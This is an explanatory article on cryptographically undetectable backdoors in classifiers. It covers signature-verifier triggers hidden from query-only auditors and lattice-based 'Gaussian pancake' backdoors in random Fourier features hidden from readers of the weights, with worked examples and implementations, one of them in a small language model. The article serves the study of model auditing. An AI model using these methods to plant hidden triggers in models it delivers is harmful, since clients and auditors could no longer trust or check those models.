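# Undetectable Backdoors in Classifiers: Query Access versus Access to the Weights

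## What is an undetectable backdoor?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject". Most classifiers are now built by machine learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit a set of labelled examples. Training takes computing power and expertise that many organisations lack, so they pay an outside provider to do it or download a finished model. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that a dishonest provider leaves in such a model. Anyone who holds the secret backdoor key can change the classifier's output by slightly altering the input. On ordinary inputs, the classifier behaves as the client expects.

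Security researchers have built backdoors in neural networks since at least 2017, and others have built tools to find them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a provider can plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. One of their constructions hides the backdoor from anyone who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Another hides it even from someone who reads every weight, but works only for a particular training method.

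### The bank and the loan classifier

To illustrate the problem, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. Before accepting the model, the bank tests it on held-out data, which are labelled applications that were not used in training and that resemble those the bank expects to receive. Snoogle cannot easily cheat on this test, because a classifier that got many ordinary applications wrong would fail.

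The test samples only the kinds of applications that customers usually submit. A trigger input is an application that someone has altered with the backdoor key so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. If trigger inputs made up one in a trillion of the applications the bank would normally receive, a million held-out cases would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including one. This rarity doesn't hinder Snoogle, because the key holder can make trigger inputs on demand. The company could sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which low-order digits of the requested amount to change to guarantee approval.

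Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, had already measured how little a backdoor changes a network's accuracy on held-out data. They modelled a client who accepts any network whose held-out accuracy reaches a target. They then trained 90 networks to classify handwritten digits correctly unless one pixel in the corner was bright, with one network for each combination of a true digit and a wrong label. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On images with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's chosen label at least 99.91% of the time.

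### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

The formal definition has two parts, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the place of the honest training procedure, the algorithm that the client believes the provider is running. Like any training algorithm it draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier, but it also returns a backdoor key, bk. Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a trigger input x′. For a classifier h₁ whose two possible outputs are −1 and +1, the pair must satisfy

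- ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ, and
- h₁(x′) = −h₁(x) for every x in a stated set S of inputs.

The double bars stand for a distance, which the definition does not specify. It may be the number of coordinates that differ or the ordinary straight-line distance. The bound γ limits how far the cleaned profile can be from the customer's real one. S can be the set of all inputs, although a construction may have to exclude those whose score is almost exactly on the boundary between the two answers. Another version of the definition covers models that return a score between −1 and 1. In that version, the key holder picks one end of the scale, and Activate must bring the score within β of that end.

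A backdoor can meet both conditions without being hidden. For example, a provider could add a line of code that approves every application for an amount ending in 37 cents. With S as the set of rejected applications, this would be a backdoor by the definition, but anyone who read the code would notice it.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

Concealment enters through a game. A referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the referee runs the honest training procedure, Train, on data from D. On tails the referee runs Backdoor on the same kind of data and keeps the key back. The referee then gives the resulting model to a distinguisher, an efficient algorithm that stands in for the auditor, and the distinguisher must answer "honest" or "backdoored". Blind guessing succeeds half the time. What counts is the distinguisher's advantage,

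|Pr[A(h₀) = 1] − Pr[A(h₁) = 1]|,

where A is the distinguisher, an output of 1 means "backdoored", h₀ comes fresh from Train and h₁ comes fresh from Backdoor. An advantage of 0.1 corresponds to a right answer 55% of the time. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage, whatever the data distribution.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which sets how hard the backdoor is to find. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, and it may use randomness. A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. This definition accounts for repeated tests. An auditor with an advantage of 1/n¹⁰ could play the game on many freshly trained models and reliably tell whether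 the provider plants backdoors, still in polynomial time. A negligible advantage remains negligible after any polynomial number of rounds.

These statements are about growth and give no figure for any particular n. An attacker would have to choose n large enough to defeat real computers, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the input must then have more than n coordinates, or at least more than n bits. A photograph is easily large enough, but a loan application with five short fields might not be, so the bank example is better read as an illustration than as a worked case.

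The limit on computing time is essential because an auditor with unlimited time could try every possible key. Nobody can prove outright that no shortcut exists, because such a proof would also settle the best-known open question in computer science by showing that P differs from NP. Cryptographers therefore argue by reduction. They take a problem that has resisted long study, assume that no efficient algorithm solves it, and show how to convert any efficient distinguisher into such an algorithm. If the assumption holds, no efficient distinguisher exists.

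Confidence in a reduction should depend on the assumption behind it. The construction that resists detection by queries needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and already underlie much of cryptography. The construction that resists detection by someone reading the weights needs a more specific assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. One lattice problem is to decide whether the shortest step between two grid points is below a given length or exceeds it by a large factor. Another is to find a full set of short, independent steps. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that even a quantum computer cannot efficiently solve both in the worst case. This means only that every efficient algorithm fails on some lattices, which is a weaker assumption than failure on typical ones. Encryption designed to survive quantum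 computers relies on the same family of problems, so an auditor who could find the backdoor would also have weakened the basis of that encryption.

### Two distributions and a named procedure

The game compares the distribution of classifiers that Train might produce with the distribution that Backdoor might produce. The word "undetectable" has no meaning when applied to one particular file. For any fixed backdoored network, someone could write a program that recognises exactly that network, but the program would be useless against the next one. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) says that for any single backdoored network, a defence that detects the backdoor exists, and also that no defence stops every attack. Despite the apparent conflict, both statements are compatible with the formal definition.

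The guarantee is also always relative to Train. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier result by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, who showed how a trainer could supply a model that fits the training data perfectly, mislabels everything else and still appears to generalise well. Their model is an obfuscated program, whose code is deliberately scrambled to be unreadable. Natural training algorithms do not produce such programs, so a client who had ordered an ordinary neural network could tell the difference by inspecting the model. For the same reason, a backdoored model that passes as the output of one training algorithm may be immediately obvious if the client had asked for another.

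If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise a distinguisher could win the game by measuring accuracy. The same holds for any other property that the distinguisher can check efficiently with the access it has. The bank's held-out test is one efficient distinguisher, and the definition covers all of them, including those that nobody has devised yet.

### What the auditor can see

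How strong the guarantee is depends on what the distinguisher receives. Goldwasser and colleagues define three levels of access.

At the weakest level, the detector receives only averages, over the data distribution, of some function of the model's output and the correct label, such as the error rate. A backdoor is undetectable at this level if each such average differs by at most a fixed tolerance ε between honest and backdoored models. The client in *BadNets*, who checks only held-out accuracy, has roughly this level of access.

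The next level is query access. The distinguisher can choose inputs, including ones based on earlier answers, and read the outputs, but it does not see how the model computes them. If it cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one this way, the backdoor is black-box undetectable. At the third level, the distinguisher receives the full description of the model, which for a neural network is all its weights and connections. If it still cannot tell the two models apart, the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

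Goldwasser and colleagues use the two names to describe the detector's access to the model. In both cases, the attacker trained the model and has seen all of it. The names can mislead because much of the security literature uses them to describe the attacker. Hong and colleagues, for instance, assume a "white-box attacker", who knows the architecture and weights of the network under attack.

White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability. Anyone who holds the full description of a model can run it on any input, so a distinguisher with the full description could imitate any successful query-only distinguisher and win the game by the same margin. The converse is false. The query-resistant construction adds to the classifier a checker for digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the public key can verify. No efficient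 series of queries triggers the checker, but someone who reads the model may well find the checker there.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the two guarantees incomparable because the white-box construction is better on one property and the black-box construction is better on another.

### Can an observer copy the trick?

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing trigger inputs doesn't help an observer make new ones. Without this property, several of Snoogle's customers might compare their original applications with the cleaned ones and work out how to clean others without paying.

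The definition of non-replicability compares two situations. In the real world, an observer without the key receives the backdoored model and may send inputs of their choice to the key holder, who returns a trigger input for each. In the ideal world, the observer receives only the model. In either world, the observer succeeds by producing two inputs within γ of each other that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer in the real world, there is an efficient observer in the ideal world whose probability of success is at most negligibly lower.

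The comparison is necessary because the model may have weak spots that nobody planted. An observer might find two close inputs with different outputs by ordinary search, and a definition that didn't allow for this might be impossible to satisfy. An observer could also cheat by taking a trigger input the key holder has supplied, pairing it with some other unaltered point close to it, and presenting the two as a new discovery. To prevent this, the definition requires that the second input in the pair not be one the key holder returned.

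The signature construction is non-replicable, since collecting valid signatures does not enable anyone to forge another. The white-box construction lacks this property. It applies to random Fourier features (RFF), a learning method that passes inputs through randomly drawn cosine functions and trains only a linear classifier on their outputs. The construction's Activate algorithm adds the same vector, which is the key, to every input. Anyone who sees one trigger input and its original can recover the key by subtracting the original from the trigger input.

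| | Signature construction | RFF construction |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Models trained with RFF |
| Query-only auditor | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Auditor who reads the weights | May see the added checker | Cannot detect it |
| Observer who sees trigger inputs | Gains nothing | Can copy it after one pair |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case |

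Goldwasser and colleagues left open in 2022 whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Planted backdoors and adversarial examples

Honestly trained classifiers also change their answers after small alterations to an input. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples, and a trigger input looks like one from the outside. Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, unlike backdoors, which someone inserts. The 2022 definitions express this difference in origin as precise differences.

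Anyone can search for natural adversarial examples, but making a trigger input requires the key. Even if a training algorithm produces models without adversarial examples, a dishonest provider can return a model that looks like the algorithm's output but has a trigger input close to every input. Proof that the provider ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data does not rule out a backdoor, because in the RFF construction the provider tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

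Goldwasser and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from ordinary adversarial examples by the size of the change to the input. For inputs with d coordinates, a typical point lies within a distance of about √d of the boundary between the two answers, for any classifier that does not give nearly everything the same label. Their backdoor needs a change of only about dᵋ, where ε can be small. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 1/4, and leaving constants aside, the backdoor needs a change of 10, compared with 100 for the general bound. But √d is only an upper bound, and ordinary image networks often have adversarial examples much closer than that, so the contrast is less sharp than these figures suggest.

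Suppose anyone can find adversarial examples within distance γ in honestly trained models. Then Train, with a copy of the model as the "key" and a standard search for such examples as Activate, already counts as an undetectable backdoor on the inputs where the search succeeds. No distinguisher can separate the backdoored and honest models because they are identical. The definition is nontrivial where honest training leaves no such examples to find, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues keep returning to robust training algorithms, which are designed to leave none.

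Suppose Train always returns a perfectly robust classifier, and an efficient certifier approves every robust classifier and rejects every other. The certifier would approve the honest model and reject the backdoored one, so it would distinguish the two, contradicting undetectability. In the shorter version of their paper, published at FOCS 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors rule out efficient certifiers of this kind for every robust training algorithm, existing or future. The argument is that general for certifiers that only query the model, because the signature construction works with every training procedure. For certifiers that read the weights, the argument needs a robust training procedure with a white-box undetectable backdoor, and the paper constructs white-box backdoors only for particular procedures.

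In 2020, Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already used signatures for the opposite purpose, to build classifiers that have adversarial examples no efficient adversary can find.

### What "undetectable" meant before 2022

Young and Yung formalised backdoors in cryptographic algorithms in 1997, and in the 2010s, after the Snowden revelations, one was exposed in Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random-number generator. Machine learning researchers, however, had no agreed definition of "backdoor", and each group used the word for whatever its own experiments had tested.

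Gu and colleagues considered a backdoor stealthy if it passed validation, but their backdoors were not hard to see inside the networks. The networks that read digits had developed filters dedicated to the trigger, and a network that read road signs had groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) turned such traces into a detection method. They studied a different threat, in which the user trains the network but an outsider has corrupted some of the data. With 250 corrupted images, they could make a network misclassify more than 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. But the corrupted images stood out statistically in the network's internal representation of the data. Removing the outliers and retraining brought the misclassification rate to within 1% of that of a network trained on clean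 data. They wrote that an undetectable attack would have to rule out these traces or show that training never creates them. This condition is demanding, but it covers only one method of detection.

Hong and colleagues changed the weights of a finished network directly, without using corrupted data. They claimed that the attack "does not introduce artifacts", by which they meant that it got past the defences they tried. But they also wrote that there could be "no winner in the cat-and-mouse game" of attack and defence. They expected no general defence to appear, by analogy with malicious code in ordinary software, which no automatic tool can reliably find.

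The 2022 definition requires a backdoor to evade every efficient algorithm, not just a list of specific tools. A new detector cannot overturn a proof that a backdoor meets this definition unless it refutes the hardness assumption or the auditor has access that the definition did not allow for. The claim is narrower, though, because it applies only to a named training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues think it plausible that some of the handcrafted backdoors would also meet the formal standard, but neither they nor Hong's group proved it for any of them.

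## How can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can only query the model?

Someone who can only query a model learns about it one input at a time. A backdoor can be hidden from them if its trigger is a condition that inputs almost never meet by accident, but that the key holder can make any input meet with a small change. Goldwasser and colleagues add a checker for such a condition alongside the original classifier. The combined model returns the classifier's answer unless the input passes the check, in which case it returns an answer that the attacker has written into the input. The paper first uses a simple checksum to show how the trigger works, then replaces it with a digital signature.

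### A checksum as the trigger

The checksum uses only the signs of the input's coordinates. A coordinate counts as 1 if it is zero or positive and as 0 if it is negative. The provider divides the coordinates into n groups, I₁ to Iₙ, and picks a secret pattern of n random bits, v₁ to vₙ. A group has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and parity 0 otherwise. The checksum holds when

parity(Iᵢ) = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

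The provider also reserves one coordinate, whose sign gives the model's answer whenever the checksum holds.

Suppose an input has 12 coordinates with signs 1011 0010 1110, in three groups of four, and the secret pattern is 101. All three groups have parity 1, so only the middle group fails to match. Flipping any one sign in that group makes the checksum hold. If the reserved coordinate is the first one, the model now answers +1. To get −1 instead, the attacker flips the first coordinate and then flips another in the same group to restore its parity. The attacker never needs more than four changes, one for each group and one for the answer.

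A tester would soon trigger the backdoor in this toy version, because a random input matches all three parities with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value such as n = 2048, for inputs with many more coordinates, which lowers the probability to 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, less than one in 10⁶¹⁶. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so each group would hold 73 or 74 of them. The attacker would change at most 2,049 values, about 1.4% of the total, and each change would flip only the sign. Almost any member of a group will do, so the attacker can usually pick one close to zero, where the flip makes little difference.

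Choosing queries cleverly hardly helps, because each query tests one pattern of parities, and a query that doesn't trigger the backdoor rules out only that pattern among 2²⁰⁴⁸. More computing time between queries doesn't change this. The checksum is therefore already black-box undetectable, and proving this requires no unproven assumption.

But anyone who reads the network's weights can find the parity gates and the secret pattern, and start making trigger inputs. The backdoor is also easy to copy from examples of trigger inputs. In the 12-coordinate case, an observer who knows the groups needs only one example, because its parities are the secret pattern. If the observer doesn't know the groups, they can collect many trigger inputs and work out the groups with ordinary linear algebra, because every trigger input satisfies the same n equations.

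### Replacing the checksum with a signature

With the checksum, anyone who knows how to check the condition also knows how to meet it. A digital signature scheme separates these two abilities. It consists of three algorithms:

- Gen produces a secret signing key, sk, and a public verification key, vk.
- Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ on a message.
- Verify uses vk to accept or reject a message and a claimed signature.

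The construction needs a "strongly unforgeable" signature scheme. The definition involves a forger who knows vk and can request signatures on any messages they like. The forger wins by producing a valid pair of message and signature that differs from every pair they received, so a new signature on an already signed message counts. In a strongly unforgeable scheme, every efficient forger has only a negligible probability of winning.

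The provider treats each input of d bits as three consecutive parts, (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, has as many bits as a signature, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. If h₀ is the original classifier, the backdoored model h₁ is

- h₁(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and
- h₁(w, y, σ) = h₀(w, y, σ) otherwise.

On an ordinary input, the positions of y and σ hold ordinary data, which the original classifier still uses, so the client loses no accuracy. The backdoor key is sk, and the model contains only vk. To make a trigger input, Activate keeps w unchanged, sets y to 0 for the answer +1 or to 1 for the answer −1, signs w and y together, and overwrites the last part of the input with the signature. This works for every input.

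With 10,000 input bits and a 512-bit signature, w has 9,487 bits. A trigger input differs from its original in at most 513 bits, so the straight-line distance between them is at most √513, or about 22.6. Roughly half the overwritten bits will usually have the right value already, so a typical distance is about 16.

Whether a person would notice such a change depends on where the bits are. In a photograph, they can be the lowest-order bits of the pixel values, but text has no equivalent place to hide them. In the master's thesis *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) added a signature backdoor to a small language model that compares the meanings of two sentences. The backdoor did not reduce the model's accuracy, but the signature took up 256 characters at the end of the input, which no human reader would miss.

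Signing w ties each signature to one input, so the digits that get one customer's loan approved don't work on another customer's application. As van Harskamp points out, the signature must also cover the answer bit, y. Otherwise, an observer could flip that bit in a trigger input to make a new trigger input that gives the opposite answer.

### Why queries do not reveal the backdoor

The proof shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor with queries could also forge signatures. Suppose a tester has a 5% advantage in telling h₀ from h₁. The two models give the same answer to every input that doesn't contain a valid signature, so the tester's verdict can differ only in runs where it submits one. The tester must therefore submit a valid signature in at least 5% of runs.

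A forger who knows only vk can exploit this as follows:

1. The forger runs the honest training procedure to obtain a classifier h₀.
2. The forger starts the tester and answers each query with h₀.
3. Before answering, the forger applies Verify to the query.
4. When Verify accepts, the forger stops and presents the message and signature in that query as a forgery.

Until the forger stops, the tester receives exactly the answers that h₁ would have given. The forger therefore succeeds at least 5% of the time, without the signing key and without requesting any signatures. Training, testing and verification all run in polynomial time, so the forger is efficient. This contradicts the security of the signature scheme. The same argument applies to any advantage that is not negligible.

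The bank's held-out test is a special case of querying the model. If ordinary loan applications contained valid signatures often enough to change the measured error rate, anyone could forge signatures by collecting ordinary applications and checking them for valid signatures.

Naor and Yung in 1989 and Rompel in 1990 showed how to build secure signatures from any one-way function, so the construction needs no stronger assumption. The provider does not have to rely on a particular problem, such as factoring large numbers. If someone broke one signature scheme, the provider could build the next backdoor with another.

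The construction works with any training procedure because the provider can add the verifier to a finished classifier of any kind, without access to its training data. The only requirement is that the input be longer than the signature plus one bit.

### Why trigger inputs do not help an observer

The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable. Suppose an observer in the real world of that definition, who can collect trigger inputs, produces two nearby inputs that get different answers, neither of which the key holder supplied. If either contained a valid signature, the observer would have forged it. So, except with negligible probability, neither input passes the verifier's check, and their answers differ only because the original classifier also gives them different answers.

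An observer in the ideal world, who receives no trigger inputs, could also have found such a pair. This observer generates new signing and verification keys, replaces the model's verification key with the new one, and runs the real-world observer's procedure on the altered model. Whenever the procedure needs a trigger input, the ideal-world observer makes one with the new signing key. The resulting pair exploits a weak spot in the original classifier, which is the same in both models, so the pair also works on the unaltered model. The genuine trigger inputs therefore gave the real-world observer no advantage.

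This argument needs a small correction to the published definition, which bars supplied trigger inputs only from the second place in the pair. An observer could get around the rule by listing a supplied trigger input first and its unaltered original second. Barring supplied trigger inputs from both places fixes this and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged.

If the original classifier has no adversarial examples, nobody without the key can efficiently find a new adversarial example for the backdoored version, even after studying polynomially many trigger inputs.

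### What a reader of the weights can and cannot do

Part of the protection extends to people who have the whole model. Goldwasser and colleagues state that someone with the full description of h₁ still cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from h₀. This is because the description contains only the public key, vk. If someone could find such an input, a forger could build h₁ from vk alone, give it to that person, and read a forged signature off the result. Later researchers extended this idea to language models. The checksum offers no similar protection, because a reader who finds the secret pattern can use it at once.

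Once the weights are open, the construction still keeps people from finding a trigger input, but it doesn't keep them from noticing the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues write that they "make no effort to hide the signature scheme" from someone who reads the model. In van Harskamp's language model, the verifier is a clearly separate function in the code, and van Harskamp says that anyone who sees the full model can easily detect it.

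An auditor who finds the verifier can remove it. If the bank has kept its old applications, the auditor can also use the public key to check which ones contain valid signatures, and so identify the customers who used the backdoor. The auditor still cannot make a new trigger input to demonstrate the problem.

### A verifier that looks more like a neural network

A provider might try to make the verifier less conspicuous by building it from the same kind of units as the rest of the network, which is always possible in principle. A perceptron is a unit that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, it computes a logical AND. Perceptrons can also compute the other basic logical operations, so a network of them can run any verification algorithm.

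A direct translation of the signature verifier into a neural network might need many more layers than the original classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by enlarging the signature to include a record of every step of the verification. The network can then check all the steps in parallel, each check involving only a few bits, and combine the results with one large AND. This verifier needs only a fixed number of layers, c, and adding it to a network of depth d gives a network of depth max(c, d). The longer signature means that more bits must be changed in each trigger input.

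Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a verifier with only four layers, based on a lattice signature scheme by Cash, Hofheinz, Kiltz and Peikert. In this scheme, the message m and the signature σ are strings of bits that must satisfy a set of equations

m · Aᵢ · σ = yᵢ (mod q).

The matrices Aᵢ and the target numbers yᵢ belong to the public key, and these targets have nothing to do with the answer bit y. "Mod q" means that only the remainder after division by q matters. Without the secret key, it is hard to find a string of 0s and 1s that satisfies all the equations, or even one that comes close. The network checks them as follows:

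1. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. The second layer adds up these products with the weights given by the public key, subtracts the target, and applies the function sin(πz/q) to each result z.
3. The third layer outputs 1 for each equation whose sine is close enough to zero, and 0 for the others.
4. The fourth layer outputs 1 only if every equation passed.

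The sine checks whether the weighted sum and the target leave the same remainder when divided by q, because sin(πz/q) is zero exactly when z, the difference between them, is a multiple of q. With q = 8 and a target of 3, a weighted sum of 19 gives z = 16, so the sine is 0 and the equation passes. A sum of 21 gives z = 18, so the sine is about 0.71 and the equation fails under any tolerance below that.

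Adding this verifier to a network of depth d gives a network of depth max(d, 4), so the network gets deeper only if d is less than 4. But it can get much wider, because the first layer needs one unit for each pair of a message bit and a signature bit. If each string has 1,000 bits, that is a million units.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that such a network "looks like" a naturally trained one, but they put the phrase in quotation marks and say they could not formalise it. Proving white-box undetectability would require an honest training procedure whose weights are indistinguishable from this network's, and none is obvious. Obfuscating the circuit with known methods would not supply the proof. The verifier has a layer of exact pairwise products, whole-number weights fixed by a public key, and sine units that most networks don't have. An auditor expecting an ordinary image classifier might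 ask what these were for.

There is also little practical evidence. Van Harskamp considered using this signature scheme, found no existing implementation, and chose a different scheme because this one's speed and security in practice were unclear.

### Inputs that are not bits

The proof of undetectability treats every input as a string of bits, but most neural networks accept real numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the extension is easy, for instance by using the sign of each coordinate as a bit. That works if the model first converts every coordinate to exactly 0 or 1. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) can't do this for every real number. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and can't jump from 0 to 1. A tester could therefore feed the verifier a "bit" of 0.4, which the proof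 does not cover.

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deep Neural Cryptography* that this also matters for other cryptographic algorithms. They found that the natural way of writing block ciphers, which encrypt data with a secret key, as ReLU networks is insecure. By submitting numbers other than 0 and 1, they broke these networks in time that grows only linearly. Their attack on full AES-128, a standard cipher, succeeded every time. This shows that a security proof for bits may not hold once the same algorithm runs inside a ReLU network, although the attack does not directly threaten the signature backdoor, whose verifier contains no secret key.

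Gerault and colleagues also proposed a protected design, with a proof of security, that adds a constant number of layers and a linear number of neurons. The proof applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. In September 2026, Kim and Lee's *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* described an attack on the protected version of AES that uses floating-point arithmetic, the standard way of storing rounded numbers. They consider it an open question whether the design as a whole can be guaranteed secure at finite precision.

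### An implementation for images

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for image classification and measured its accuracy and speed. They ran the verifier alongside the neural network as a separate component. A trigger image carries a short message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels, but looks the same as the original. If the signature is valid, the verifier changes the network's answer to a wrong label.

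Ngo and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on two datasets. CIFAR-10 has images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, and they scaled the larger ImageNet pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. They used two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2. Ed25519 produces 512-bit signatures, which fit into images of either size. Dilithium2 is meant to resist quantum computers, but its signatures have about 19,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so they used Dilithium2 only on ImageNet. Both schemes gave the same ImageNet accuracy.

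| Images and model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unstamped images, clean model | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Stamped images, clean model | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Misplaced stamp, backdoored model | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Valid stamp, backdoored model | 0.80% | 1.03% |

The backdoor changed nothing unless the stamp was in the right place, and then it made almost every answer wrong. This agrees with the theory, but it tests accuracy, not undetectability. Ngo and colleagues did not try to catch the backdoor with a range of queries, and they rely on the 2022 proof for their claim that it is undetectable.

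Their version is also weaker than the original in that its signature covers only the short message in the stamp (a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label). The stamp would therefore remain valid on a different image, and an observer who obtained one trigger image could reuse its stamp. Ngo and colleagues restate the proof of non-replicability, but that proof depends on a signature that covers everything outside itself.

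The stamp is also fragile, because one wrong pixel stops the backdoor from working. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's images reach the model unprocessed, but a service that resized or compressed incoming images would probably destroy the stamp by accident.

A model's legitimate owner can also use this mechanism. In one of three such applications, Ngo and colleagues used signatures as a watermark to prove ownership. They assigned arbitrary labels to 100 images of handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 model gave the assigned label for all 100 images with valid signatures and for 14 without them.

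The largest practical drawback was the delay. Extracting the message and a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 normally takes to classify it. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, which are already slower, and Ngo and colleagues expect that running the extraction in parallel would reduce it. In their published algorithm, the extraction runs on every image, stamped or not, so every query would be slow. The formal definition of query access gives the tester only the model's answers, but a real tester could also time them and notice that a small classifier was taking far longer than it should.

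## How can a backdoor be hidden from someone who can read every weight?

Anyone who reads the weights can find the signature backdoor, because the provider must add a verifier that an honestly trained model would not contain. A backdoor hidden from such a reader can't add any parts. Goldwasser and colleagues hid one in the random numbers that some training algorithms use. The provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, except that it draws certain random numbers from a slightly different distribution. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can tell the two distributions apart. But someone who holds the key can use the difference to flip the model's answer on almost any input.

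### Random Fourier features

The construction applies to models trained with random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. A linear classifier adds up an input's coordinates with a weight on each, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. It is quick to train, but it can only separate two categories with a flat boundary. RFF passes the input through random cosine functions first, which lets the boundary curve. For inputs with d coordinates, training has four steps:

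1. Draw m random vectors, g₁ to gₘ. Each has d coordinates, drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw m random phases, b₁ to bₘ, uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. Turn each training input x into m features, φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).
4. Train a linear classifier on the features. This gives the weights w₁ to wₘ.

The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The finished model outputs the sign of its score, w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

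Training adjusts only the weights in step 4. The vectors and phases stay as they were drawn, and an auditor expects them to look random. The backdoor works whichever method the client chooses for step 4, even one designed to resist adversarial examples.

### A pattern hidden in Gaussian vectors

The attacker changes only step 1. They pick a secret vector, the backdoor key bk, and draw each g so that ⟨g, bk⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 2.5. Otherwise, g looks like an ordinary Gaussian vector.

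Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Ordinary Gaussian vectors form a round cloud. The attacker's vectors fill the same cloud but lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, like a stack of pancakes. If the key has length γ, neighbouring layers are 1/γ apart. The layers would show up as stripes on a two-dimensional plot, but in hundreds of dimensions they are visible only from directions almost exactly in line with them, which an auditor doesn't know.

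The pattern comes from the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced. Someone receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either z is uniformly random and has nothing to do with y, or

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1).

In this formula, u is a secret vector of length 1, e is a small Gaussian error with standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The problem is to decide which kind the given pairs are.

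Keeping only the pairs whose z is close to one chosen value produces pancakes. Bruna and colleagues chose 0, which puts γ⟨y, u⟩ close to a whole number. Goldwasser and colleagues chose 1/2 and set bk = γu, which puts ⟨y, bk⟩ close to a half-integer.

### How the key flips the label

To make a trigger input, Activate adds the key to the original input. This changes each ⟨g, x⟩ by ⟨g, bk⟩, which is almost exactly a half-integer. The function cos(2πt) repeats each time t grows by 1 and changes sign each time t grows by 1/2, so

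cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Every feature changes sign, and so does their weighted sum. A model with three features shows the effect:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨g, x⟩ + b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Feature value for x | 0.809 | −0.309 | 0.588 |
| Weight | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| ⟨g, bk⟩ | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| ⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b | 0.6 | −1.2 | 2.65 |
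| Feature value for x + bk | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.588 |

The score for x is about 1.0, and the score for x + bk is about −1.0. The same key works on other inputs because the sign change doesn't depend on x. It doesn't depend on the weights either, so the attacker doesn't need to change step 4. The model computes the same formula for every input and contains no code that checks for a trigger.

In practice, the inner products are close to half-integers, but not exactly equal to them. If each is within τ of a half-integer, each feature misses an exact sign change by at most a constant times τ. When the squares of the weights add up to 1, the error in the whole score is at most a constant times τ√m. The label is certain to flip only if the original score was further from zero than this bound.

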